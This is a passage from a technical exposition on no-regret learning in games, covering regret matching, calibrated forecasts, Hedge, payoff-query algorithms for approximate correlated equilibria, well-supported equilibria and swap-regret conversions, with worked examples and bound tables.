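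| Round | Row, column | Row: yield→dare | Row: dare→yield | Column: yield→dare | Column: dare→yield | Chance that row switches next | Chance that column switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dare, dare | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | yield, yield | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | yield, yield | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | dare, yield | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 5 | dare, yield | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
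| 6 | dare, yield | 2 | −1 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

After the crash, each driver's average regret for not having yielded is 2, so each switches with probability 2/4 = 1/2. Both switch. Daring instead of yielding would have gained each driver 1 in total, or 1/2 per round, so each dares next with probability (1/2)/4 = 1/8. Both yield again in round 3, which raises the regret for having yielded to 2/3 per round and the switching probability to 1/6. In round 4, the row player dares while the column player yields.

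From that point the column player has no reason to leave "yield", because the loss of 2 in round 4 has cancelled the two earlier gains of 1. The row player still has a regret of ¼ per round from the crash, which gives a 1 in 16 chance of going back to yielding. That regret disappears in round 5, after which neither driver switches again, since each further round makes their current action look better.

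After six rounds, the record of play gives probability 1/6 to the crash, 1/3 to both yielding and 1/2 to the row player daring alone. Under this distribution, the row player's gain from yield→dare is ⅓ × 1 = ⅓, matching the table's 2 ÷ 6. The gain from dare→yield is ⅙ × 2 − ½ × 1 = −⅙, which also matches the table. The only positive regrets are the row player's for yield→dare and the column player's for dare→yield, each totaling 2. Neither total can change any more, so each average regret after T rounds is 2/T, which falls to 0.01 by round 200.

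### Why the regrets vanish

The proof is easiest for a variant in which the player ignores their last action and draws the next one from the stationary distribution of the regret matrix. This is the balancing distribution that the mediator uses against the deviator in the existence proof. After round 2 in the table, the row player's total regrets are 1 for yield→dare and 2 for dare→yield. Under the stationary distribution, the row player yields with probability ⅔, because ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ × 2. Under regret matching, they would instead yield with probability 7/8.

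For each pair j, k, let S(j→k) be the total regret so far if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let Q be the sum of the squares of these numbers. A new round adds some amount A(j→k) to each total, and A is 0 unless the player played j in that round. So the new value of Q is at most

Q + 2 Σ S(j→k)·A(j→k) + Σ A(j→k)².

With payoffs between 0 and 1, the last sum is at most m − 1, since only the pairs that start with the action just played contribute. The expected value of the middle sum is what a deviator with weights S would win from this player. The stationary distribution makes this expected value 0, whatever the other players do. In the example, it is ⅔ × 1 × 1 + ⅓ × 2 × (−1) = 0 if the column player yields and ⅔ × 1 × (−2) + ⅓ × 2 × 2 = 0 if the column player dares.

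So Q grows by at most m − 1 per round on average, and its expected value after T rounds is at most (m − 1)T. No single total regret can exceed the square root of Q, so the expected average regret for any pair is at most √((m − 1)/T). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.01. Swap regret sums one regret for each of the m actions, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which relates sums to sums of squares, bounds its expected value by m/√T. Hart and Mas-Colell note that no procedure can improve on the order 1/√T in general. If the other players randomise in the same way every round, chance alone produces errors of that size.

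This argument is a case of David Blackwell's approachability theorem from 1956. Blackwell considered a player who receives a list of payoffs each round and wants their average to approach some convex target set. Here the list contains the m(m − 1) regrets, and the target is the region where none of them is positive. The player can make the average approach the target if, whenever the average is outside it, some way of randomising keeps the expected next list from pointing further outwards, whatever the others do. The positive regrets R point from the nearest point of the target to the current average. With the stationary distribution, the expected next list is at right angles to R, so including it moves the average back towards the target.

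Regret matching itself fails this test in individual rounds. With a 7/8 probability of yielding, the middle sum after round 2 is 7/8 × 1 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 × (−1) = 5/8 if the column player yields, so regret is expected to grow. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore analyze blocks of many rounds. After t rounds, one more round changes an average regret by an amount of order 1/t, so the switching probabilities are nearly constant over a block much shorter than t. The player's actions then follow almost the same Markov chain throughout the block. After many steps of such a chain, the probability of each action is nearly the same from one step to the next, so the flows into and out of each action nearly balance, as they would under the stationary distribution.

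Regret matching is the simpler of the two procedures, since it needs only one row of the regret matrix and no equations to solve. However, its guarantee assumes that the other players don't set out to exploit it, and opponents who knew a player's procedure could keep that player's regrets positive. The stationary variant requires the player to solve a system of m linear equations every round, but it drives the player's internal regrets to zero against any opponents who choose without seeing the player's current draw.

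An even simpler version uses external regret. For each action k, the player computes how much more they would have earned by always playing k, sets negative values to zero, and plays each action with probability proportional to its value. Much of the later literature uses "regret matching" to mean this rule. The same argument as before bounds the expected average external regret by √((m − 1)/T), but the record of play approaches only the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

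### What the randomness does

Hartline shows that no deterministic rule can keep regret low against every sequence of payoffs. Suppose that in every round the rule's chosen action pays 0 and all the others pay 1. Anyone who knows the rule can set these payoffs in advance. The player earns nothing in T rounds, while some fixed action would have paid at least T/2, so the average external regret is at least ½. If the player randomizes, someone who knows the rule can predict only the probabilities, and the approachability argument shows that the right probabilities keep regret low.

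Identical deterministic rules can trap players in bad outcomes even when they aren't trying to hurt each other. Suppose two players each choose between two actions and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If they start with different actions and each switches whenever switching looks better, they swap actions forever and never match. Each of the two mismatches then occurs half the time, and either player could gain ½ on average by committing to one action. Regret matching avoids this cycle because each player stays put with positive probability, so sooner or later one switches while the other doesn't, and they match. In the proof for regret matching, this chance of staying put also prevents the Markov chain from alternating between two actions indefinitely.

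The most famous learning rule, fictitious play, is deterministic and can fail too. In this rule, proposed by George Brown in 1951, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as in the past, and plays the best response. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) examines it in a game due to Lloyd Shapley. Both players pick a number from 1 to 3. The row player earns 1 if the numbers are equal, and the column player earns 1 if their own number is the next one up, where 1 comes after 3. Play cycles through the six profiles in which someone wins, staying at each one longer than at the one before. The only correlated equilibrium confined to those six profiles gives each of them probability 1/6, and the frequencies of play never come close to it.

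### Calibrated forecasts

Foster and Vohra keep best responses but require better forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. For forecasts of a player's actions, let N(p) be the number of rounds up to T in which the forecast was the list of probabilities p, and let f(j, p) be the fraction of those rounds in which the player chose j. The forecasts are calibrated if

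Σₚ |f(j, p) − pⱼ| · N(p)/T

tends to 0 for every action j. In a two-player game, if both players make calibrated forecasts of each other and always play a best response to them, the record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

Chicken illustrates why. Yielding is a best response for the row player exactly when the column player dares with probability at least ⅓. So whenever the row player yielded, the forecast probability of daring was at least ⅓. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the column player's long-run frequency of daring in those rounds matches the average forecast, so it is also at least ⅓. Yielding was therefore a best response to the column player's actual play in those rounds, which is the condition g(yield→dare) ≤ 0. The argument works in any game because the forecasts to which a given action is a best response form a convex set, so the action is also a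 best response to their average.

The players must break ties by a rule that doesn't change from round to round. In matching pennies, the row player wins if the two coins show the same side and the column player wins if they differ. If both players always forecast 50–50, every action is a best response. Suppose both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Each side comes up half the time, so the forecasts are calibrated, but the column player loses every round and would gain by playing the opposite side.

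Calibrated forecasting requires randomness. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, a deterministic forecaster is off by at least half every day. Foster and Vohra construct a randomised forecaster that is calibrated against any sequence. It chooses from a finite grid of forecasts, treating each as an action whose loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If it rained on half of the days with a 30% forecast, replacing every 30% with 50% would have reduced the loss, so the forecaster has internal regret. Low internal regret therefore implies calibration, up to the spacing of the grid. The forecaster achieves low internal regret by solving the same kind of balance equations as the stationary variant of regret matching.

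This makes calibration computationally demanding when there are many players. Each player must forecast the joint distribution of all the other players' actions. In a game with fifty players and two actions each, that means assigning probabilities to about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ combinations, whereas a regret matrix has two entries per player. Hart and Mas-Colell add that the grid of forecasts must become finer over time, so the system of equations keeps growing, while the regret matrix stays the same size.

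### Hedge

Hedge, also called multiplicative or exponential weights, is the standard rule for keeping external regret low. Let U(k) be the total payoff that action k would have earned the player so far, given what the others did. The player gives k the weight (1 + η)^U(k), where η > 0 is a learning rate, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With η = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles each time it would have paid. Suppose that only the first of two actions pays in rounds 1 to 3 and only the second pays in round 4. The player's expected payoffs are ½, ⅔, ⅘ and then ⅑, for a total of about 2.1. Always playing the first action would have earned 3.

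A short calculation bounds the regret. Let W be the sum of the weights, which is m at the start. For a payoff u between 0 and 1, (1 + η)^u is at most 1 + ηu, so a round in which the player expects a payoff of p multiplies W by at most 1 + ηp, which is at most e^(ηp). If P is the player's total expected payoff over T rounds, W ends up no larger than m·e^(ηP). It is also at least as large as the weight of the best single action, (1 + η)^B, where B is that action's total payoff. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + η) ≥ η − η² gives

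P ≥ (1 − η)B − (ln m)/η.

Since B is at most T, choosing η = √(ln m / T) makes the total external regret at most 2√(T ln m) and the average regret at most 2√(ln m / T). A small η makes the player slow to recognise a good action, while a large η makes them overreact to recent payoffs.

Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on average regret is about 0.017 with two actions and about 0.053 with a thousand. For the external version of regret matching, the bound is 0.01 with two actions and about 0.32 with a thousand. Soleymani and Piliouras point out that if all the players use Hedge, their play reaches an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after on the order of log m / ε² rounds. With more than two actions, players who want a correlated equilibrium need a rule that controls internal or swap regret, such as the stationary variant of regret matching.

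### What convergence leaves open

The theorems show that the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but not that it settles on one, and regret matching can't settle on most of them. If the record were a correlated equilibrium from some round on, all regrets would be zero, so nobody would switch and the record would converge to a single pure Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that if the record doesn't converge to such an equilibrium, it must leave the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often.

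This excludes Aumann's distribution for Chicken. Under that distribution, deviating from any recommendation strictly lowers a player's expected payoff, so every distribution close to it is also a correlated equilibrium. If the record of play converged to it, all regrets would eventually be zero and play would freeze at one cell. In the six-round example, play froze with the row player daring and the column player yielding, for payoffs of 7 and 2 instead of the 5 each they would expect with the mediator.

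Players' current strategies may not settle down even when the record of past play does. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) study follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of learning rules that includes Hedge. They prove that a Nash equilibrium can be both stable and attracting under these dynamics only if it is strict, meaning that each player has a unique best response, which makes it a pure equilibrium. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium, so its 50–50 equilibrium can't be both stable and attracting for the players' current probabilities. With vanishing regret, each player's average frequency of heads still approaches one half, because the game is zero-sum. In general games, no uncoupled rule of this kind always reaches a Nash equilibrium.

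Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, every correlated equilibrium, including the worst for the players, is the limit of some calibrated forecasts and best responses. Designing dynamics that avoid the worst outcomes is unlikely to be possible for games with short descriptions. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, by Barman and Ligett (2015), shows that in such games it is NP-hard to find the best equilibrium, and even to determine whether any coarse correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff than the worst one.

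Their construction starts from a game in which it is hard to tell whether any profile has a total payoff of at least W. It splits the total payoff of every profile equally among the players and gives each player an extra action, "opt out". A player who opts out alone gets W/n and everyone else gets 0. If two or more players opt out, each of them gets s/n, for a fixed s that is smaller than W but at least W/n, and the others get 0. Everybody opting out is an equilibrium with total payoff s, and no equilibrium has a lower total payoff.

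Any better coarse correlated equilibrium must sometimes use profiles in which nobody opts out, because the total payoff is at most s in every other profile. Committing to opt out never lowers a player's payoff when someone has already opted out, and it gives the player W/n when nobody has. So the players can prefer not to commit only if at least one of the original profiles has a total payoff of W or more. An algorithm that could decide whether a better equilibrium exists would therefore also solve the original hard problem.

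The result extends to approximate equilibria and to correlated equilibria. Barman and Ligett note that replacing the short description with a black box for payoffs doesn't make the problem easier. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding approximate correlated equilibria with nearly the highest total payoff in aggregative games. In these games, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short numerical summary of everyone's actions, as in a market where each firm's profit depends on its own output and total output.

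## From regret dynamics to a payoff-query algorithm

An algorithm can find an approximate correlated equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one for the players, by simulating the regret dynamics. It runs a copy of the learning rule for each player and queries payoffs as the simulated players need them. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) describe this algorithm and bound its running time in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, and Hart and Nisan take their bound for randomised algorithms from it.

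### Simulating all the players

1. Give every player equal probabilities on their m actions.
2. Draw an action for each player from their current probabilities, independently. The draws make up one pure profile.
3. For each player, look up what each of their m actions pays against the others' drawn actions.
4. Update each player's regrets, and compute the player's probabilities for the next round from them.
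5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then check whether every regret is at most ε. If so, output the record of play. If not, start again from step 1.

Step 4 can use any rule that keeps internal regret low against arbitrary opponents, including the stationary variant of regret matching. The test in step 5 needs no further payoff queries, because the algorithm has already queried every payoff that the regrets depend on.

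Suppose there are three players with two actions each, and the draw is 101, so players 1 and 3 play action 1 and player 2 plays action 0. The algorithm queries 101, then 001 to find the payoff player 1 would have received by switching, and likewise 111 for player 2 and 100 for player 3. Each player now knows the payoffs of both their actions in this round.

### How many rounds are enough

Two errors keep the regrets above zero. The first comes from learning. The rule that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use guarantees that no pair of actions has an average regret above 2√(ln m / T), if we calculate regret from the player's probabilities instead of the actions drawn. The second comes from drawing the actions at random. For one player and one pair of actions, this adds more than β to the average regret with probability at most e^(−2β²T). There are n·m(m − 1) combinations of a player and a pair of actions,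 so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most n·m(m − 1)e^(−2β²T). Because this bound falls exponentially in T, the number of rounds depends on n only through its logarithm.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi conclude that 16 ln(nm/δ)/ε² rounds are enough for every regret to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Hart and Nisan set δ = ½, which gives

T = 16 ln(2nm)/ε².

A run then succeeds with probability at least ½, so the algorithm needs at most two runs on average. Each round takes n·m payoff look-ups, where a look-up means one player's payoff at one profile. The expected total is therefore at most

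2nmT = 32nm ln(2nm)/ε².

For two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound gives the following numbers.

| Players | Rounds per run | Look-ups per run | Expected total, at most | Payoffs in the full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7,011 | 280,000 | 561,000 | 21 million |
| 50 | 8,477 | 848,000 | 1.7 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 9,586 | 1.9 million | 3.8 million | 1.3 × 10³² |

Going from 20 players to 100 multiplies the number of look-ups by about 7 and the size of the table by about 6 × 10²⁴. With fourteen players or fewer, the bound exceeds the number of payoffs in the table, so it is better to read the whole table and solve the linear program. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many look-ups, or about 170 million for fifty players.

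The constant 16 is larger than necessary. With T as large as the formula requires, the learning error is at most ε/2, and the probability that random variation adds another ε/2 for a given pair is at most (2nm)⁻⁸. For fifty players with two actions each, that is less than one in 10¹⁸, so practically every run succeeds and the expected total is about half the bound. About 1,100 rounds, instead of 8,477, would be enough for a success probability of ½.

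### What the error means

The test in step 5 measures the error pair by pair, so it bounds internal regret, but swap regret can be m times as large. Running the algorithm with ε/m in place of ε guarantees a swap regret of at most ε. This multiplies the number of rounds by m² and raises the total to 32nm³ ln(2nm)/ε².

For fifty players, the conversion multiplies the number of look-ups by four with two actions, to about 6.8 million, and by a hundred with ten actions, to about 1.1 billion. The conversion is unnecessary if a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough. Using the pairwise test instead doesn't help with ten actions and ε = 0.1, because uniform random play passes it. With other learning rules, the number of queries grows much more slowly with m. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs nm·(log nm)^O(1/ε)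 queries.

### One query can inform every player

The simulation doesn't use most of the payoffs its queries return. In a round with fifty players and two actions each, the algorithm queries 51 profiles and receives all fifty players' payoffs at each, or 2,550 payoffs, but it uses only 100 of them. When it queries the profile in which player 1 has switched actions, for example, it uses only player 1's payoff.

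Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, point out that at most n·m queries per step are enough to simulate dynamics in which several players move at once. They ask how much better an algorithm could do without simulating the players. Goldberg and Roth answer this question for approximate correlated equilibria of two-action games, where they show that the number of profiles an algorithm must query grows like log n, not n log n.

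Their algorithm also simulates Hedge for every player, but it uses the same queries to estimate all the players' payoffs. In each round, it draws N profiles from the players' current probabilities and queries all of them. Suppose that a player chose action 0 in 600 of 1,000 sampled profiles and action 1 in the other 400. The player's average payoff in the 600 estimates what action 0 earns, and the average in the 400 estimates what action 1 earns. The comparison is fair because the players draw their actions independently, so the others behave the same way, on average, in both groups.

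The sample must be somewhat larger when there are more players, because all 2n estimates must be accurate at the same time. An average of s payoffs between 0 and 1 is off by more than β with probability at most 2e^(−2β²s). Goldberg and Roth set β = ε/4, which is 0.025 for ε = 0.1. With a hundred times as many players, each action must therefore be observed ln(100)/(2β²), or about 3,700, more times.

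The number of rounds doesn't depend on n. The players update on estimates of their expected payoffs, so chance affects each round much less, and Hedge with two actions needs only 16 ln 2/ε² rounds, or about 1,100 for ε = 0.1. Errors in the estimates add at most 2β = ε/2 to a player's regret, and learning adds the other ε/2. The output gives equal weight to every profile sampled across all rounds.

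The theorem bounds the number of queries by log n/ε⁵, up to smaller logarithmic factors, although the paper's introduction mentions log n/ε². The fifth power comes from 1/ε² rounds, 1/ε² observations of each action for accuracy, and another 1/ε because a player may choose an action so rarely that a large sample contains few observations of it.

This last point also reveals a gap in the 2013 proof. The sample size is large enough only if every player chooses each action with probability at least ε/2. Goldberg and Roth show that Hedge keeps the probabilities that high for a limited number of rounds. For ε = 0.1, that number is about 90, but the algorithm runs for 1,100 rounds. An easy fix is for each player to ignore the learning rule with probability ε and toss a fair coin instead. Then no action's probability falls below ε/2, the player's regret rises by at most ε/2, and the dependence on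 n stays logarithmic.

If we take the constants in both proofs at face value, the logarithm lets Goldberg and Roth's algorithm use fewer queries than the plain simulation only in games with more than about 20,000 players. For fifty players and ε = 0.1, the theorem's sample size is about 440,000 profiles per round, or nearly 500 million in total, while the plain simulation queries fewer than 900,000 profiles on average.

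A simulation can also use a single query per round if the players learn only from the payoffs they receive, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's reinforcement procedure. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state that the empirical distribution of play still converges to the set of correlated equilibria, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

### Log n or n log n

Hart and Nisan's O(n log n) bound and Goldberg and Roth's O(log n) bound are both correct, and the difference depends partly on what counts as a query. Goldberg notes in *Learning Game-theoretic Equilibria via Query Protocols* that if a query returned only one specified player's payoff, the number of queries would change by a factor of at most n. For two-action games with ε fixed, the two algorithms compare as follows.

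| | Profiles queried | Single payoffs used |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with every player's alternatives (Hart and Nisan) | O(n log n) | O(n log n) |
| Shared samples (Goldberg and Roth) | O(log n) | O(n log n) |

Both algorithms use on the order of n log n payoffs. Goldberg and Roth's algorithm gets them from fewer profiles because it uses all n payoffs that each query returns. This saving would disappear if each player's payoff counted as a separate query, for example because each player had to compute and report it.

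### Why log n queries are necessary

Goldberg and Roth show that no algorithm can do better than log n by constructing a random game in which a fair coin chooses a secret good action for each player. For each combination of the others' actions, the good action pays 1 and the other action 0 with probability ⅔, and the reverse happens with probability ⅓. Each query gives a noisy hint about every player's good action. After a few queries, most players' hints favor the right action, but the algorithm has to satisfy all the players at once, and with enough players, the hints will probably favor the wrong action for at least one of them.

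Suppose the algorithm makes Q queries. Even if it always picks the action that looks best for a player, the player earns 0 with probability at least ⅓ each time, and so earns 0 in every query with probability at least (1/3)^Q. Each hint changes the odds between the player's two possible good actions by a factor of 2. After Q hints the odds are at most 2^Q to 1, so even the best guess is wrong with probability at least about 1/2^Q. The probability that a given player earns 0 in every query and the algorithm guesses their good action wrong is therefore about (1/6)^Q. If there are at least 6^Q players, this probably happens to at least one of them.

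The algorithm can't find a good recommendation for this player. If its output uses only profiles it has queried, the player always gets 0 and would get 1 by switching actions, so committing to the action they play less often raises their payoff by at least ½. On profiles the algorithm hasn't queried, the good action has an average payoff of ⅔ and the other ⅓. Recommending each action half the time gives the player ½ on average, which is 1/6 less than the good action, and favouring one action gives them even less if the other is the good one. Either way, the player's regret is at least 1/6.

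Any algorithm with an error below 1/6 therefore needs more than log₆ n queries to succeed with probability ½. This includes randomised algorithms because, by Yao's principle, randomising doesn't help an algorithm against a game that is itself random. If the good action pays with probability (k − 1)/k instead of ⅔, the same argument shows that log n queries, with the logarithm in base k(k − 1), are not enough for an error below ½ − 1/k. The argument therefore covers every fixed ε below ½.

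The two bounds grow at the same rate with n but otherwise differ greatly. For a million players and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is eight queries and the upper bound is more than 800 million.

### Well-supported equilibria

An approximate correlated equilibrium may give a player terrible advice, as long as it does so rarely. A recommendation that comes up one time in a hundred can cost the player the whole range of payoffs and still add only 0.01 to their regret. Goldberg and Roth define a stricter notion that excludes this. A distribution is an **ε-well-supported correlated equilibrium** if, for every player i and all actions j and k,

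gᵢ(j→k) ≤ ε · (probability that i's recommendation is j).

In other words, a player who has heard their recommendation expects to gain at most ε by switching to any other action. Since the probabilities of a player's recommendations sum to 1, such a distribution also has swap regret of at most ε.

Goldberg and Roth illustrate the difference with players standing in a line, each choosing 0 or 1. The first player earns 1 for playing 1 and nothing for playing 0. Every other player earns 1 for copying the player in front of them and nothing otherwise. Suppose a mediator picks a number r from 0 to 99 at random, tells the first r players to play 1 and tells everyone else to play 0. Only player r + 1 would gain by switching. Each player is in that position with probability at most 0.01, so this is a 0.01-approximate correlated equilibrium, even though every player from the hundredth on always plays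 0.

For any ε below 1, the only well-supported equilibrium is for everyone to play 1. The first player would gain 1 by disobeying a recommendation to play 0, so the mediator can never make it. Since the first player always plays 1, the mediator can never recommend 0 to the second player either, and the same argument applies to each later player in turn.

Regret-based dynamics don't find well-supported correlated equilibria in general. In the first round of a simulation, player 1 plays 0 with probability ½, and that round stays in the record however long the simulation runs. Given the recommendation 0, player 1 would gain 1 by switching. An approximate Nash equilibrium can be turned into a well-supported one, but Goldberg and Roth note that the method fails for correlated equilibria. In the line of players, for example, changing player 1's bad recommendations from 0 to 1 gives player 2 bad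 advice two times in a hundred instead of one. Correcting player 2 makes it three times for player 3, and by the hundredth player the advice is always bad.

Goldberg and Roth prove that any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to n to find a well-supported equilibrium, even in two-action games and for any ε below 1. They modify the line of players so that player i's payoff depends on the actions of everyone in front of them. For each combination of those actions, a fair coin decides which of player i's actions pays 1 and which pays 0. As before, there is only one well-supported equilibrium. To find player i's action in it, the algorithm has to know the equilibrium actions of everyone in front of player i, because the coins for other combinations contain no information about the coin for that one.

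On average, each query settles fewer than two players. Suppose the algorithm has found the right actions of the first ten players and uses them in its next query. The result reveals player 11's action whether or not the algorithm guessed it correctly. It reveals player 12's action only if the guess for player 11 was right, which has probability ½, and player 13's only if both guesses were right. The expected number of players settled is therefore less than 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so finding the equilibrium for fifty players takes about 25 queries or more. In the same game, finding an ordinary approximate equilibrium takes only on the order of log n queries. The same proof shows that finding an ordinary ε-approximate equilibrium with fewer than 1/ε profiles in its support takes a linear number of queries.

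In the other direction, Goldberg and Roth give an algorithm that finds well-supported equilibria if the game belongs to a known class whose games can each be described in p bits. The algorithm keeps a list of all the games in the class that agree with the query answers so far, at most 2^p of them.

1. Construct a hypothetical game in which each payoff is the median of that payoff over all the games on the list.
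2. Compute a well-supported Nash equilibrium of the hypothetical game.
3. Test it on the real game, by sampling profiles from it, giving each player each of their actions in turn, and querying the results.
4. If all the answers match the hypothetical game, output the equilibrium. Otherwise remove every game that disagrees with the answers, and go back to step 1.

An answer that differs from the median rules out at least half of the games on the list, so there are at most about p rounds. The algorithm makes on the order of nm·p·log(p)/ε queries in total. It can still take exponential time, both to go through a list of 2^p games and to find Nash equilibria. When no short description exists, p is exponential in n and the bound is too large to be useful. Goldberg and Roth left open how many queries it takes to find well-supported correlated equilibria in that case.

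## Games with many actions

Coarse correlated equilibria are barely harder to find in games with many actions per player than in games with two, but correlated equilibria are much harder to find. With m actions, external regret is measured against only m deviations, one to each fixed action, while swap regret is measured against mᵐ, one for each rule that replaces actions with others, or ten billion when m is ten.

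The bound for Hedge implies that average regret against N alternatives is at most ε after 4 ln N/ε² rounds. For external regret, the alternatives are the m actions, so N = m. For swap regret, a player could run Hedge on the mᵐ replacement rules, but this takes m times as many rounds, since ln(mᵐ) = m ln m. With a thousand actions and ε = 0.1, the number of rounds rises from about 2,800 to about 2.8 million. The player would also have to keep a weight for each of the mᵐ rules.

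The extra factor of m arises because swap regret measures each action only on the rounds in which the player used it. Suppose a player spreads T rounds evenly over m actions whose payoffs are coin tosses. Each action gets T/m rounds, and on those rounds some substitute will, by luck, have earned about √(T/m) more. A replacement rule can choose a substitute for each action separately, so the gains add up to about √(Tm), or √(m/T) per round. Getting this below ε takes about m/ε² rounds.

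### One learner for each action

In *From External to Internal Regret* (2007), Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any learner with low external regret into one with low swap regret without listing the rules. The player runs m copies of the learner, one for each action, and copy j learns what to play instead of action j. Each round has four steps.

1. Every copy j proposes a probability distribution qⱼ over the m actions.
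2. The player finds probabilities p for which p(k) = Σⱼ p(j)·qⱼ(k) for every action k, and plays according to p.
3. The player learns the payoff u(k) that each action k would have earned, and passes the payoffs p(j)·u(k) to copy j.
4. Every copy updates on its share of the payoffs.

The probabilities p in step 2 are the stationary distribution of the Markov chain that moves from j to k with probability qⱼ(k). Drawing an action from p is therefore equivalent to picking copy j with probability p(j) and then drawing the action from qⱼ.

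Suppose there are two actions. Copy 1 proposes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and copy 2 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The stationary distribution is p = (⅓, ⅔), because ⅓ × 0.4 = ⅔ × 0.2. If action 1 has payoff 0.9 and action 2 has payoff 0.3, the player's expected payoff is ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.5. Copy 1 receives the payoffs (0.3, 0.1), so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. Copy 2 receives (0.6, 0.2), so its expected payoff is 0.28. The copies' expected payoffs add up to 0.5, the same as the player's.

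This equality holds in every round and is the core of the proof. For any replacement rule f, copy j earns almost as much as it would have by always proposing f(j), because its external regret is low. Always proposing f(j) would have earned the copy what the player would have earned by replacing j with f(j). Summed over the copies, the player earns almost as much as under f, so its swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets. This covers all mᵐ rules at once, because each copy's guarantee covers all m fixed actions.

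The Hedge calculation gives the number of rounds. A copy with learning rate η falls short of its best action by at most ηB + (ln m)/η, where B is that action's total payoff to the copy. In each round, copy j receives payoffs of at most p(j), and the p(j) add up to 1, so the m values of B add up to at most T. The total swap regret is therefore at most ηT + (m ln m)/η. Choosing η = √(m ln m / T) makes the average at most 2√(m ln m / T), which reaches ε after

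T = 4m ln m/ε²

rounds. Bounding every copy's B by T separately would have given m² in place of m. Blum and Mansour obtain a bound of the same order by using learners whose regret shrinks when the best action's total loss is small.

The new bound equals that of Hedge on all the rules, but the player keeps only m² weights. A simulation that looks up n·m payoffs per round needs on the order of nm² log m/ε² look-ups, about a factor of m fewer than with the simple conversion from internal regret. For two players, the method is still not useful as a query algorithm, because it makes more look-ups than the 2m² payoffs in the whole table.

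### Learners on several time scales

In 2023 two groups independently found a way to make the number of rounds depend on m only through log m when ε is fixed. Their papers are *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, by Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, by Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues. The player runs d copies of an external-regret learner at different speeds. Let M be the number of rounds a learner needs to bring its average external regret down to δ, which for Hedge is 4 ln m/δ². Play lasts T = Mᵈ rounds. With M = 10 and d = 3, the schedule is as follows.

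| Learner | Changes its distribution | Updates on | Starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | every round | the payoffs of that round | every 10 rounds |
| Medium | every 10 rounds | the average payoffs of those 10 rounds | every 100 rounds |
| Slow | every 100 rounds | the average payoffs of those 100 rounds | never |

In every round the player plays the average of the three current distributions, which amounts to picking a learner at random and following it.

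To bound the swap regret, let B₀ be the average payoff from choosing the best action in every round with hindsight. Let B₁ be the average payoff from choosing the best single action for each block of 10 rounds, B₂ the same for blocks of 100, and B₃ the average payoff of the best single action over all 1,000 rounds. Each is at most as large as the one before.

Consider the medium learner. In each block of 100 rounds it comes within δ of the best single action, so it earns at least B₂ − δ on average. Within a block of 10 rounds its distribution doesn't change. A replacement rule turns that distribution into another one that also stays fixed for the 10 rounds, and no fixed distribution can earn more than the block's best action. So the medium learner would earn at most B₁ under any rule, and its swap regret is at most B₁ − B₂ + δ. In the same way, the fast learner's swap regret is at most B₀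 − B₁ + δ and the slow learner's at most B₂ − B₃ + δ. The average of the three is at most

(B₀ − B₃)/3 + δ ≤ 1/3 + δ,

because B₁ and B₂ cancel and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With d learners the bound is 1/d + δ.

The number of rules never enters this argument, because the bound would hold even if the rule could choose new substitutes in every block. The number of actions affects only M, through ln m. The price is that a small error requires many learners, and each additional learner multiplies the number of rounds by M. Peng and Rubinstein take d = 2/ε and δ = ε/2, which gives

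T = (16 ln m/ε²)^(2/ε).

They use Hedge as the learner. Dagan and colleagues show that any external-regret learner works, so the conversion also applies to some games with infinitely many actions. They use it to prove that approximate correlated equilibria exist in games where their existence was unknown. With ε fixed, the conversion's total computation per player grows roughly like m, compared with m³ for running the m copies and computing their stationary distributions.

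### Where each method wins

Extensive-form games are the natural example of a very large m, because each complete plan counts as an action. With forty situations and two moves in each, a player has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², plans. The table shows how many rounds the bounds above require for such a player. For the time-scale method, it uses the number of learners that minimizes Mᵈ, which is three for ε = ½ and five for ε = ¼.

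| Error ε | External regret, Hedge | Swap regret, one learner per action | Swap regret, several time scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 444 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| ¼ | 1,775 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10²³ |

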